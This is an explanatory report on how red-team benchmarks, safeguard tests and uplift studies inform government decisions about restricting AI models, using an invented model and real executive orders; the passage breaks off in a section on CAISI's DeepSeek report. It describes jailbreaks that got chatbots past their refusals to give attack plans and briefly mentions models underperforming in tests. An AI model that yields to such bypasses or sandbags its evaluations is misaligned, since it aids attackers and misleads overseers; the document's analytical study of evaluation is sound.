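# Red-team benchmarks as evidence in government decisions about dangerous AI models

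## Red-team benchmarks and the government decisions they inform

A red-team benchmark is a fixed or repeatable set of adversarial tests that measures what harmful work an AI model can do, or how often its safeguards fail. Testers act as attackers, for example by setting the model to break into practice computers or trying to get a public chatbot to help plan a bombing, and count how often the attempts succeed. Officials now see such results when they decide whether a company may release a model, to whom, and on what conditions. They tend to face the blunt question of whether a high score on hacking tasks, or a report that somebody got round a chatbot's refusals, means that the model is a dangerous weapon.

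The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations of this kind for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. It also finds that results from before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves once people use it. Officials are therefore using evidence that specialists do not fully trust, so they need to understand how far a given result applies beyond the test.

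In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two of the chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past those protections on every platform and had usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that experts whom GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

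Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that GAO had no baseline for what the same people could have put together without a chatbot. GAO agreed that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the platforms. GAO showed that public products gave dangerous help to persistent users, but not how much difference that help made. Its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

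### What a government can decide

US law has no category of "dangerous weapon" for AI models, so officials cannot decide a case by classifying a model as one. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on a power to control "emerging or foundational technologies" and on a rule about foreign military-intelligence users, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Governments can instead make a few narrower decisions, each of which requires somewhat different evidence.

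An export control requires a company to get a licence before a foreign person may receive a technology. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it new for the department to treat a model as a controlled item and online access to it as an export. However the courts rule on that, an official who imposes such a control needs some reason to think that foreign users would gain from the model, and a hacking score alone is only part of that reason.

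The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before their public release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give CAISI early access, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has typically tested models before release too, but when it will get access has become less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relays a report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from the institute until American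 authorities had tested them.

A government can also attach conditions to a release. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request and after showing officials what the model could do. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress recounts this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and argues that companies now comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, published an argument that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it. Still, the GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials' view of a model's abilities can delay a product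 without a formal order.

Last, a government can refuse to buy a model. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and the president and the defence secretary outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools. That decision arose from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, not from a red-team result, so government action against a model does not always mean that the government found it dangerous. A procurement ban also does little to protect the public from a dangerous model, because everyone else can keep using it.

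### The terms in one invented example

Suppose a company lends its model, Heron, to a government laboratory for a month. The laboratory's red-team benchmark consists of 100 hacking exercises on practice networks and 200 requests for help with network intrusion, which its staff have worded as an attacker might.

The staff first run the 100 exercises on a copy of Heron with its refusals switched off, and it completes 62. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or off.

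They then send the 200 requests to the version that customers will get. This is a safeguard test, which measures whether the released product refuses or blocks harmful requests. Fourteen requests produce a harmful answer, so the attack success rate is 7 per cent. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful output under a stated scoring rule, and it depends heavily on that rule. The laboratory counts an answer as harmful only if two specialists agree that it would advance an attack. If it had counted every answer that was not a refusal, the same transcripts might have given a rate of 20 per cent.

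The fourteen include two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. One is narrow because it gets Heron to write only a single type of malicious script. A tester tried the other on only three of the requests, but it turns out to work on nearly any request about intrusion. It is called a universal jailbreak because it unlocks a whole class of behaviour. The 7 per cent figure is almost useless for predicting what Heron will refuse when the user knows this second method.

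Finally, the laboratory measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Forty computing students try to break into a practice network in a day, half with Heron and half with a search engine and older models. Nine of the twenty with Heron succeed, and six of the twenty without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but this is a difference of only three students, which chance could easily produce.

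Real benchmarks have more complicated scoring rules. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests safeguards against national-security harms, with 500 adversarial requests in its public set. Each request has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains something a malicious person could act on. Three language models judge each answer, and its harm score is the percentage of questions on which a majority of them answer "yes". The tested model's risk score is the average harm score over all requests. A risk score of 20 could therefore describe quite different models, such as one that gives answers harmful in every listed respect to a fifth of requests, and one whose answers are all harmful in a fifth of the listed respects. This means the risk score is not an attack success rate, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

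Scale AI pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, to catch models that look safe because they refuse too much. Among models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of about 13 but refused 21 per cent of the harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 scored 16 and refused about 7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused almost no harmless requests but scored 74. An official who saw only the risk scores would not know that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about three times as many harmless requests as o3.

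### From a score to a decision

To get from "Heron completed 62 of 100 exercises" to "the government should restrict Heron", an official has to accept five claims:

1. The test measured the ability that its makers had in mind.
2. The ability carries over from the test to real attacks.
3. The ability exceeds what attackers can already get from other models and tools.
4. The safeguards around the product do not contain it.
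5. The harm that remains is enough to justify the action, given what the action costs.

Good evidence for one of these can leave the next unsupported. On measurement, Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks fail to capture the skill in their title, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates the score. Researchers have also seen models underperform in tests, which deflates it. Even if Heron's 62 is exactly right, it may measure performance on practice networks that no defenders were watching, which real attackers seldom meet. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-release results often overstate a model's practical usefulness, and this applies to criminals as much as to honest customers.

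Suppose next that Heron does work against live targets. The official still has to ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. GAO's test did not establish this, and the forty students were too few to do so. The number of exercises a model completes and the vividness of a plan it produces can't establish it either, because both describe only what happened when people had the model.

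GAO's evidence on safeguards is much stronger, since its investigators used the products as customers would and got past the safeguards on all four. But GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. If that is right, every model would fail a standard that allowed no bypasses, and finding a jailbreak does little by itself to distinguish an unusually dangerous product from an ordinary one. How much the bypass unlocks, how hard it is to find, and whether the developer can fix it matter more. Developers sometimes can fix even serious bypasses. CyberScoop described how government testers found a universal jailbreak in Claude so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching it.

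A safeguard test that finds no faults can understate the risk, because red teams with little time or limited access often miss faults. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

The last claim is about values as well as facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors find that it presents "unacceptable risks", with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The law professor Rozenshtein quotes him while criticising the government for acting on contested technical facts and without a standard. A benchmark can inform a judgement of what is unacceptable but is not enough to make one, because the answer also depends on what defenders and ordinary users lose if the model becomes unavailable.

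As a hypothetical example, an official might be 90 per cent confident that the test measured real hacking ability, 70 per cent confident that, if it did, the ability carries over to real attacks, 60 per cent confident that it then exceeds what attackers already have, and 80 per cent confident that safeguards would then fail to contain it. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 30 per cent.

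That figure does not settle the decision either way. A 30 per cent chance of grave harm may well justify a few weeks of limited release, but may not justify a worldwide ban. Somebody who argues for clearing Heron has to show that at least one of the first four claims is false, which is enough to defeat the case for restriction. GAO's missing baseline leaves the uplift from those chatbots unknown, so it cannot be used to show that there was none.

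### Capability and access

What a model can do is especially easy to confuse with what the public can get from the product. Heron's score of 62 out of 100 is evidence of capability, while the 14 harmful answers out of 200 are evidence about public access. An alarmed official may treat the laboratory score as though any subscriber could reproduce it, and a developer may respond to a finding about capability by citing the product's refusals, which concern access.

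CAISI's work illustrates the difference. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that AI companies give CAISI versions of their models with reduced guardrails. A high score on such a version is evidence of what the model can do with its protections weakened, but customers may never have access to that version, or to the model at all. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so most people could not use the abilities that caused the concern. The Commerce Department drew on the same distinction when it exempted certain "trusted partners" from its licence requirement for Mythos 5, which expanded who could use the model without changing what it could do.

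GAO tested what a customer could get from the models, and findings about access go out of date quickly. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI said that its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three answers that had fallen short of its policies. This is mildly reassuring about those prompts, but it comes from the company's own retest and leaves open whether Astra has the same knowledge and would provide it in response to a differently worded request. Access also varies among members of the public. SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, said that its moderation varies by account and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones.

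The confusion can also make a weak model look more dangerous than it is. A model may agree to help with an attack but give instructions that do not work. Its safeguards have failed, and the developer should fix them, but an attacker has gained very little. An attack success rate that counts agreement as success would rank this model as more dangerous than Heron.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can get it to do nearly everything it is capable of. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such models once released, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. A good result on a safeguard test might reasonably reassure an official about Heron while it runs on its maker's own servers, but it should count for far less if the maker plans to publish the weights.

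## Setting the threshold the evidence must meet

Heron completed 62 of its 100 hacking exercises, but that number alone doesn't show whether the model is too dangerous to release. If the government had announced that it would act on any model that completed at least half of the exercises, 62 would be a reason to act. If it had announced a threshold of 80, 62 would be a reason to clear the model. If it had announced no threshold, officials who already wanted to restrict Heron could call 62 alarming, while its maker could reply that Heron failed more than a third of the exercises.

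A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a government or developer has said it will act. Officials should set it before they see the result, because afterwards it is too easy to place it above or below the score to suit the outcome they prefer. They also need to tie it to a particular decision, such as a delay or an export control.

### From a vague threshold to a testable one

Policy discussions often start from something like "the model must not give attackers a powerful hacking capability". No experiment could show that a model meets or fails this. To make it testable, somebody has to specify the actor, the task, the success rate, the baseline for comparison, and whether the safeguards are on or off. For Heron, the result might be:

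> A computing graduate with no hacking experience, using Heron with its refusals switched off, can take control of at least half of a set of defended company networks within a week, while similar people using the best freely downloadable model can take over at most a fifth.

Neither of the laboratory's results tests this proposition. The 100 exercises involved no human attacker and no baseline. The trial with forty students had both, but it lasted a day and used a practice network. An official who had written the proposition down first would have known to commission a different test.

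Changing any of the five elements can reverse the verdict. For example, a model may greatly help a novice but not a foreign intelligence service, or save experts weeks of work but be useless to someone who can't follow its instructions. The success rate is especially hard to pin down because it depends on how many attempts count. If a model succeeds at a task on 30 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, but 30 per cent is closer if one failure would alert the defenders.

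The official also has to decide how sure to be that the model exceeds the threshold. Even if the 100 exercises are a fair sample of the task, a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent would score 62 or better by luck about one time in ten. A model with a true rate of 50 per cent would do so only about one time in a hundred. Heron's score of 62 is therefore good evidence that it exceeds a threshold of 50, but almost no help in judging whether it exceeds 60. A bigger test would reduce the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

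### The dual-use definition of 2023

President Biden's order on AI, which the Federal Register published in November 2023 as *Executive Order 14110*, defined a class of potentially dangerous models, which it called "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples:

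- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met this definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous capability. This rule is sensible for a definition of capability, because otherwise a company could exclude its model by training it to refuse, even though the model would be just as dangerous to anyone who stole the weights or got past the refusals. The rule also settles one of the five elements, since the relevant test is run with safeguards off.

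The definition is much weaker on the rest. It specifies an actor for the weapons example but not for hacking. "Substantially lowering the barrier" implies a comparison with what a non-expert could do before the model, but the definition doesn't specify which tools the non-expert already has. It also sets no success rate. Two competent laboratories could therefore run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether its performance was "high".

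The order therefore used a cruder trigger for its reporting requirement. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Such a threshold is easy to apply because a company can check it before running any red-team tests. But it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the model's abilities, so a small model that is good at hacking would fall below it.

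The companies had to give the government the results of their red-team tests and describe what they had done to improve those results. Before official testing guidance existed, this included any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had little to report. These provisions also did not forbid a company to release a model that did badly. Officials would have learned more about the models, but they would have had to work out for themselves what counted as a bad result.

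President Trump revoked the earlier order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on the order that now governs testing.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

That order, published in the Federal Register in June 2026 as *Executive Order 14409*, is narrower. It covers only "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves out biology and loss of control. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST. The order contains no public description of what a model has to be able to do to meet the threshold.

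The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the defence department. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department helps to shape the benchmark, and it houses CAISI, the part of government with the most experience of testing commercial models before release. But the NSA director does not have to consult the department about whether a particular model qualifies.

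A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public does. All of this is formally voluntary. The order attaches no penalty to the designation and does not treat covered models as something to keep away from people. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, where appropriate, for their own defence. A finding that Heron is a covered frontier model would mean that it is very good at cyber work, but would not prove that it is dangerous or settle whether it should be restricted.

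The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August 2026, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people whom the administration briefed. They told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". They also described secure storage, detailed logs of who uses the models, and a request that companies submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

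If this account is right, the definition is awkward because "state-of-the-art" describes a model's position relative to its competitors, which can change while the danger stays the same. A model that ranks first at hacking in June may rank fourth by December and still be just as able to break into a water utility. The same sources said that the framework excludes open models altogether. The government could then review a closed model but not an open one with the same hacking score, even though only the closed model's maker can still monitor its users and withdraw it.

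### The developers' own lines

Some AI companies publish their own thresholds, which are more specific than either order. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

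Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers help to better-equipped attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Someone could accurately quote the card to argue for either restricting the model or clearing it, depending on which finding they chose.

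| Threshold | Attacker | Required success rate | Baseline | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, dual-use model | Non-experts for weapons; unspecified for hacking | "High", with no number | Implied for weapons; absent for hacking | Off |
| Executive Order 14409, covered model | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Unspecified | No number | Existing bottlenecks to attacks | Off |
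| OpenAI, Critical cyber | The model, working alone | No number | None | Off |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | No number | Implied by "significant help" | Off |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Expert-backed teams | No number | Implied by "significant help" | Off |

Neither company gives a success rate in these definitions, so each uses its own judgement to assign a level from test scores. The companies also treat doubt differently from a sceptical official. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution when it released the model in February 2026. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and OpenAI then put Astra at that level in its September post *Path to Astra*. A rule that covers any model whose developer cannot rule out a capability will catch many more models than one that requires the capability to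 be demonstrated. An official who uses a company's label should find out which rule the company applied.

The label also does not determine the response. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days of calling it Critical, but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### Absolute and marginal standards

The thresholds above are mostly absolute, meaning that an official acts if a model can do some harmful thing, even if other tools can do it too. Under a marginal standard, the official acts only if the model adds enough risk beyond what those tools already pose.

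The argument for the marginal standard is strong. If a free model can already take over the same networks, restricting Heron takes it away from honest users while protecting hardly anyone. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, used this standard in its 2024 report on dual-use models with openly available weights, comparing the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technologies. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government keep monitoring.

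If applied carelessly, a marginal standard can allow a large increase in danger through a series of small ones. Suppose the government restricts a model only if it raises attackers' success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the best model already available, and each new release raises it by 8. After six releases, the success rate has risen by 48 points without the government restricting any of the models. Rival developers can make this worse, since each can truthfully cite the other's latest release as the baseline.

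One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI does this in its High threshold for biology, which compares what a novice can do using the model with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. Each year, this comparison becomes less informative about what a restriction would achieve, because attackers now have the tools of 2026. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards, which reintroduces some marginal reasoning. An official could reasonably use both baselines, the fixed one to notice that the total risk has become large and the current one to judge whether restricting this particular model would reduce it.

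*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by UK AISI, gives a useful estimate of the current baseline for cyber capabilities. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones released earlier, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack unaided. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attacks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

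If that lag holds, withholding a closed model from the public keeps its abilities from attackers for roughly half a year. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without the safeguards. But the value of the delay depends on defenders using it, and much of that value would be lost if the restriction also cut them off from the model.

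The estimate may well be too short for the newest models. AISI warned that it does not predict whether open models will match the jumps in ability seen in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In a later joint test with CAISI, reported by The Decoder, the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. It also regards its result on the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of those tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

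Comparing only success rates can also miss a difference in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of about $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A model that adds no new capability but costs a fortieth as much may let an attacker try forty times as many targets on the same budget. A marginal standard should count that as added risk, so it needs to refer to cost as well as success rates.

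### How much of the test should be secret

People who argue about the secrecy of the American process often mean different parts of it: the test tasks, the threshold, or the rules under which officials review a model. The order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios reported that the threshold is also classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The framework of review rules is not classified, but the White House decided against publishing it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

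There are good reasons to hide the tasks. If developers knew them, the answers could get into a model's training data, even by accident, and the score would stop measuring general ability. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could also train its model to fail those tasks. A realistic benchmark of advanced hacking may also draw on flaws and methods that the NSA does not want rivals to know about. Even a description of what the benchmark covers would give a foreign intelligence service some idea of which abilities the United States can detect and which it has overlooked.

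These reasons apply much less to the threshold. The government could publish a proposition like the one for Heron above, with an actor, a task and a success rate, and keep every benchmark task secret. AISI publishes how many of its short tasks are at each of four difficulty levels, how many years of experience each level corresponds to, and how much computing each attempt may use. Readers can tell from this roughly what a score means.

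US export rules have long used public thresholds. The Commerce Department's regulations list encryption products partly by key length, and computers and advanced chips by measures of performance. Exporters can look up the number and know whether they need a licence. But companies can also design products to fall below a published threshold. After the department set a limit on chips' connection speed in October 2022, Nvidia designed a version for China, the A800, that fell below it, and the department had to rewrite the rule a year later. An AI developer might likewise tune a model to fall just under a published threshold.

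The comparison with hardware also has a flaw that supports the case for secrecy. An engineer can calculate a chip's performance from its design, but a developer can learn a model's hacking ability only by testing it, and a published threshold is of limited use without the tests. Still, a company that knows the actor, task and success rate can build a similar test and find out roughly how close its model is to the threshold, instead of having to ask the government.

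Some companies are better placed to ask than others. According to Fortune (2026), the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, to go over the framework in August, but left much of the industry without knowing which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Smaller companies may have to guess at rules that large companies have read and can plan around, although Axios' sources expected that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework anyway.

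In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that this would take more time and resources. The extra time could be a problem because the whole review lasts at most 30 days, but her proposal answers the main objection to outside scrutiny, that it would leak the test.

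Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September 2026 to force disclosure of the framework, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group argued that the executive now chooses which companies can release their products, without legislation or oversight. That claim goes further than the text of the order, though the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 gives it some support. The group also suspects that officials could use unpublished rules to reward friends and punish critics, which is hard to test partly because the rules are secret.

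The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. The public reason for withholding the framework is weak. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't show that publication would do any harm, and the government could publish the review rules without revealing any test tasks.

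### What the law requires officials to prove

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets no general standard of proof for deciding to control a technology, such as an AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used the act's power over "emerging and foundational technologies" against two Anthropic models. The act directs agencies to identify which of these technologies are essential to national security. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment period.

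Those considerations make marginal risk legally relevant. If Chinese developers already give away a model with similar abilities, that bears on both foreign development and the likely effect of a control. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag is evidence of whether such a model exists. But an agency can consider a factor and still decide the other way. The act does not specify how large the gap must be, or how sure the agency must be that it exists.

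Other export rules come closer to a standard of proof. To put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Under the rule on military-intelligence users, the department can notify a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that its product will reach such users. Both tests are about who might get a technology and what they would do with it. A score on a hacking benchmark is relevant to how much harm they could do, but not to who they are.

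Courts provide only a weak check. Ordinarily, a company can sue a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. The 2018 act exempts export-control functions from this review. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department has exceeded its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's listing on the Entity List. The court required a violation of a clear and mandatory statutory limit, not just an ordinary mistake of law or fact.

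A company that disputes a finding under Executive Order 14409 cannot rely on the order to challenge it, since the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A restriction may therefore survive in court on evidence that a careful tester would reject, and the officials who decide will usually have to set the standard of proof themselves.

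## Who brings results to officials, and with what interests

An official who has set a threshold for Heron still needs a result to compare with it, and someone else usually supplies that result. How the result arrives affects what the official can learn from it. Heron's score of 62 out of 100 would look quite different in a private briefing by its maker than in a government laboratory's report.

| Route | What the official gets | What tends to be missing |
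|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | One striking success, with an expert on hand to explain it | Failed attempts, and what the expert could do without the model |
| Testimony | A summary, often with a forecast | The questions, the answers and the scoring |
| Developer's system card | Many scores, and a verdict on the developer's own threshold | Outside replication, and tests that the developer chose not to publish |
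| Government laboratory report | Scores for several models on the same tests | The private test tasks, and often a comparison with people who lack the model |
| Rival's report | A specific fault in a competitor's product | The rival's own product under the same attack |
| Leak or second-hand remark | A conclusion | Nearly all the details of the test |

A system card is the technical document a developer publishes with a new model. It can contain findings that are awkward for the developer, such as Anthropic's finding about how Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers. But the developer chooses the tests, sets the threshold, and judges whether its model has crossed it. A rival has reason both to look harder for faults and to exaggerate them. Amazon, for example, develops its own models, and its report on Claude Fable 5 figured in the June 2026 export controls.

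### The test tubes and the testimony of 2023

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. An account carried by the MIT Media Lab adds that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has warned for years about the dangers of synthetic biology, had prepared the box. He asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen, and it gave him accurate instructions. A colleague, whom the account does not name, then took the unassembled pieces to the meeting.

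The officials learned that an expert could get correct instructions from a chatbot and obtain the pieces. They did not see anyone assemble a pathogen. As in GAO's later test, there was also no baseline to show what could be done without the chatbot. Esvelt knows the field well enough to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and he might have filled the same tubes using published papers.

Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, did more systematic work that year. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that Anthropic had first approached the firm to red-team its models. His staff wrote several dozen questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the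 time, and some critical ones nearly always. Versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse.

A model that is right only sometimes is less useful to a novice, who can't tell which answers to trust. Casagrande acknowledged this and other limits, which an official who saw only the test tubes would not have learned. He described a small study that the RAND Corporation ran with his team, in which groups planned a biological attack on paper. Groups with a model planned the operational side significantly better than groups with only the internet, but the scientific side did not differ significantly. He called the finding preliminary because few groups took part, and described the lack of a large comparison as "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

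Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the Senate a similar warning in July 2023. According to Fox News, he testified that existing models could fill in some of the steps towards a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said Anthropic had briefed government officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". Senators could not check the extrapolation from the testimony alone, because they would have needed the test questions and the scores of successive models.

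The two to three years in his forecast ended in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers, which gives the forecast some support. But the forecast went further, to AI enabling many more people to attack on a large scale. The finding also comes from the company that made the forecast.

The two men's warnings were probably not fully independent, because Anthropic had brought in Gryphon to test its models. An official who heard from both men in 2023 might have counted their warnings as separate.

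President Biden's executive order, which included reporting rules for biological tests, came that autumn. It mentions neither the test tubes nor the testimony, and timing alone is weak evidence that they influenced it. Either way, reporting was a proportionate response to this kind of evidence, because it would give officials more results to examine without restricting any model based on a demonstration.

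### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

A government laboratory can run the same tests on several models. CAISI did this in a report of 30 September 2025 on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

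The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

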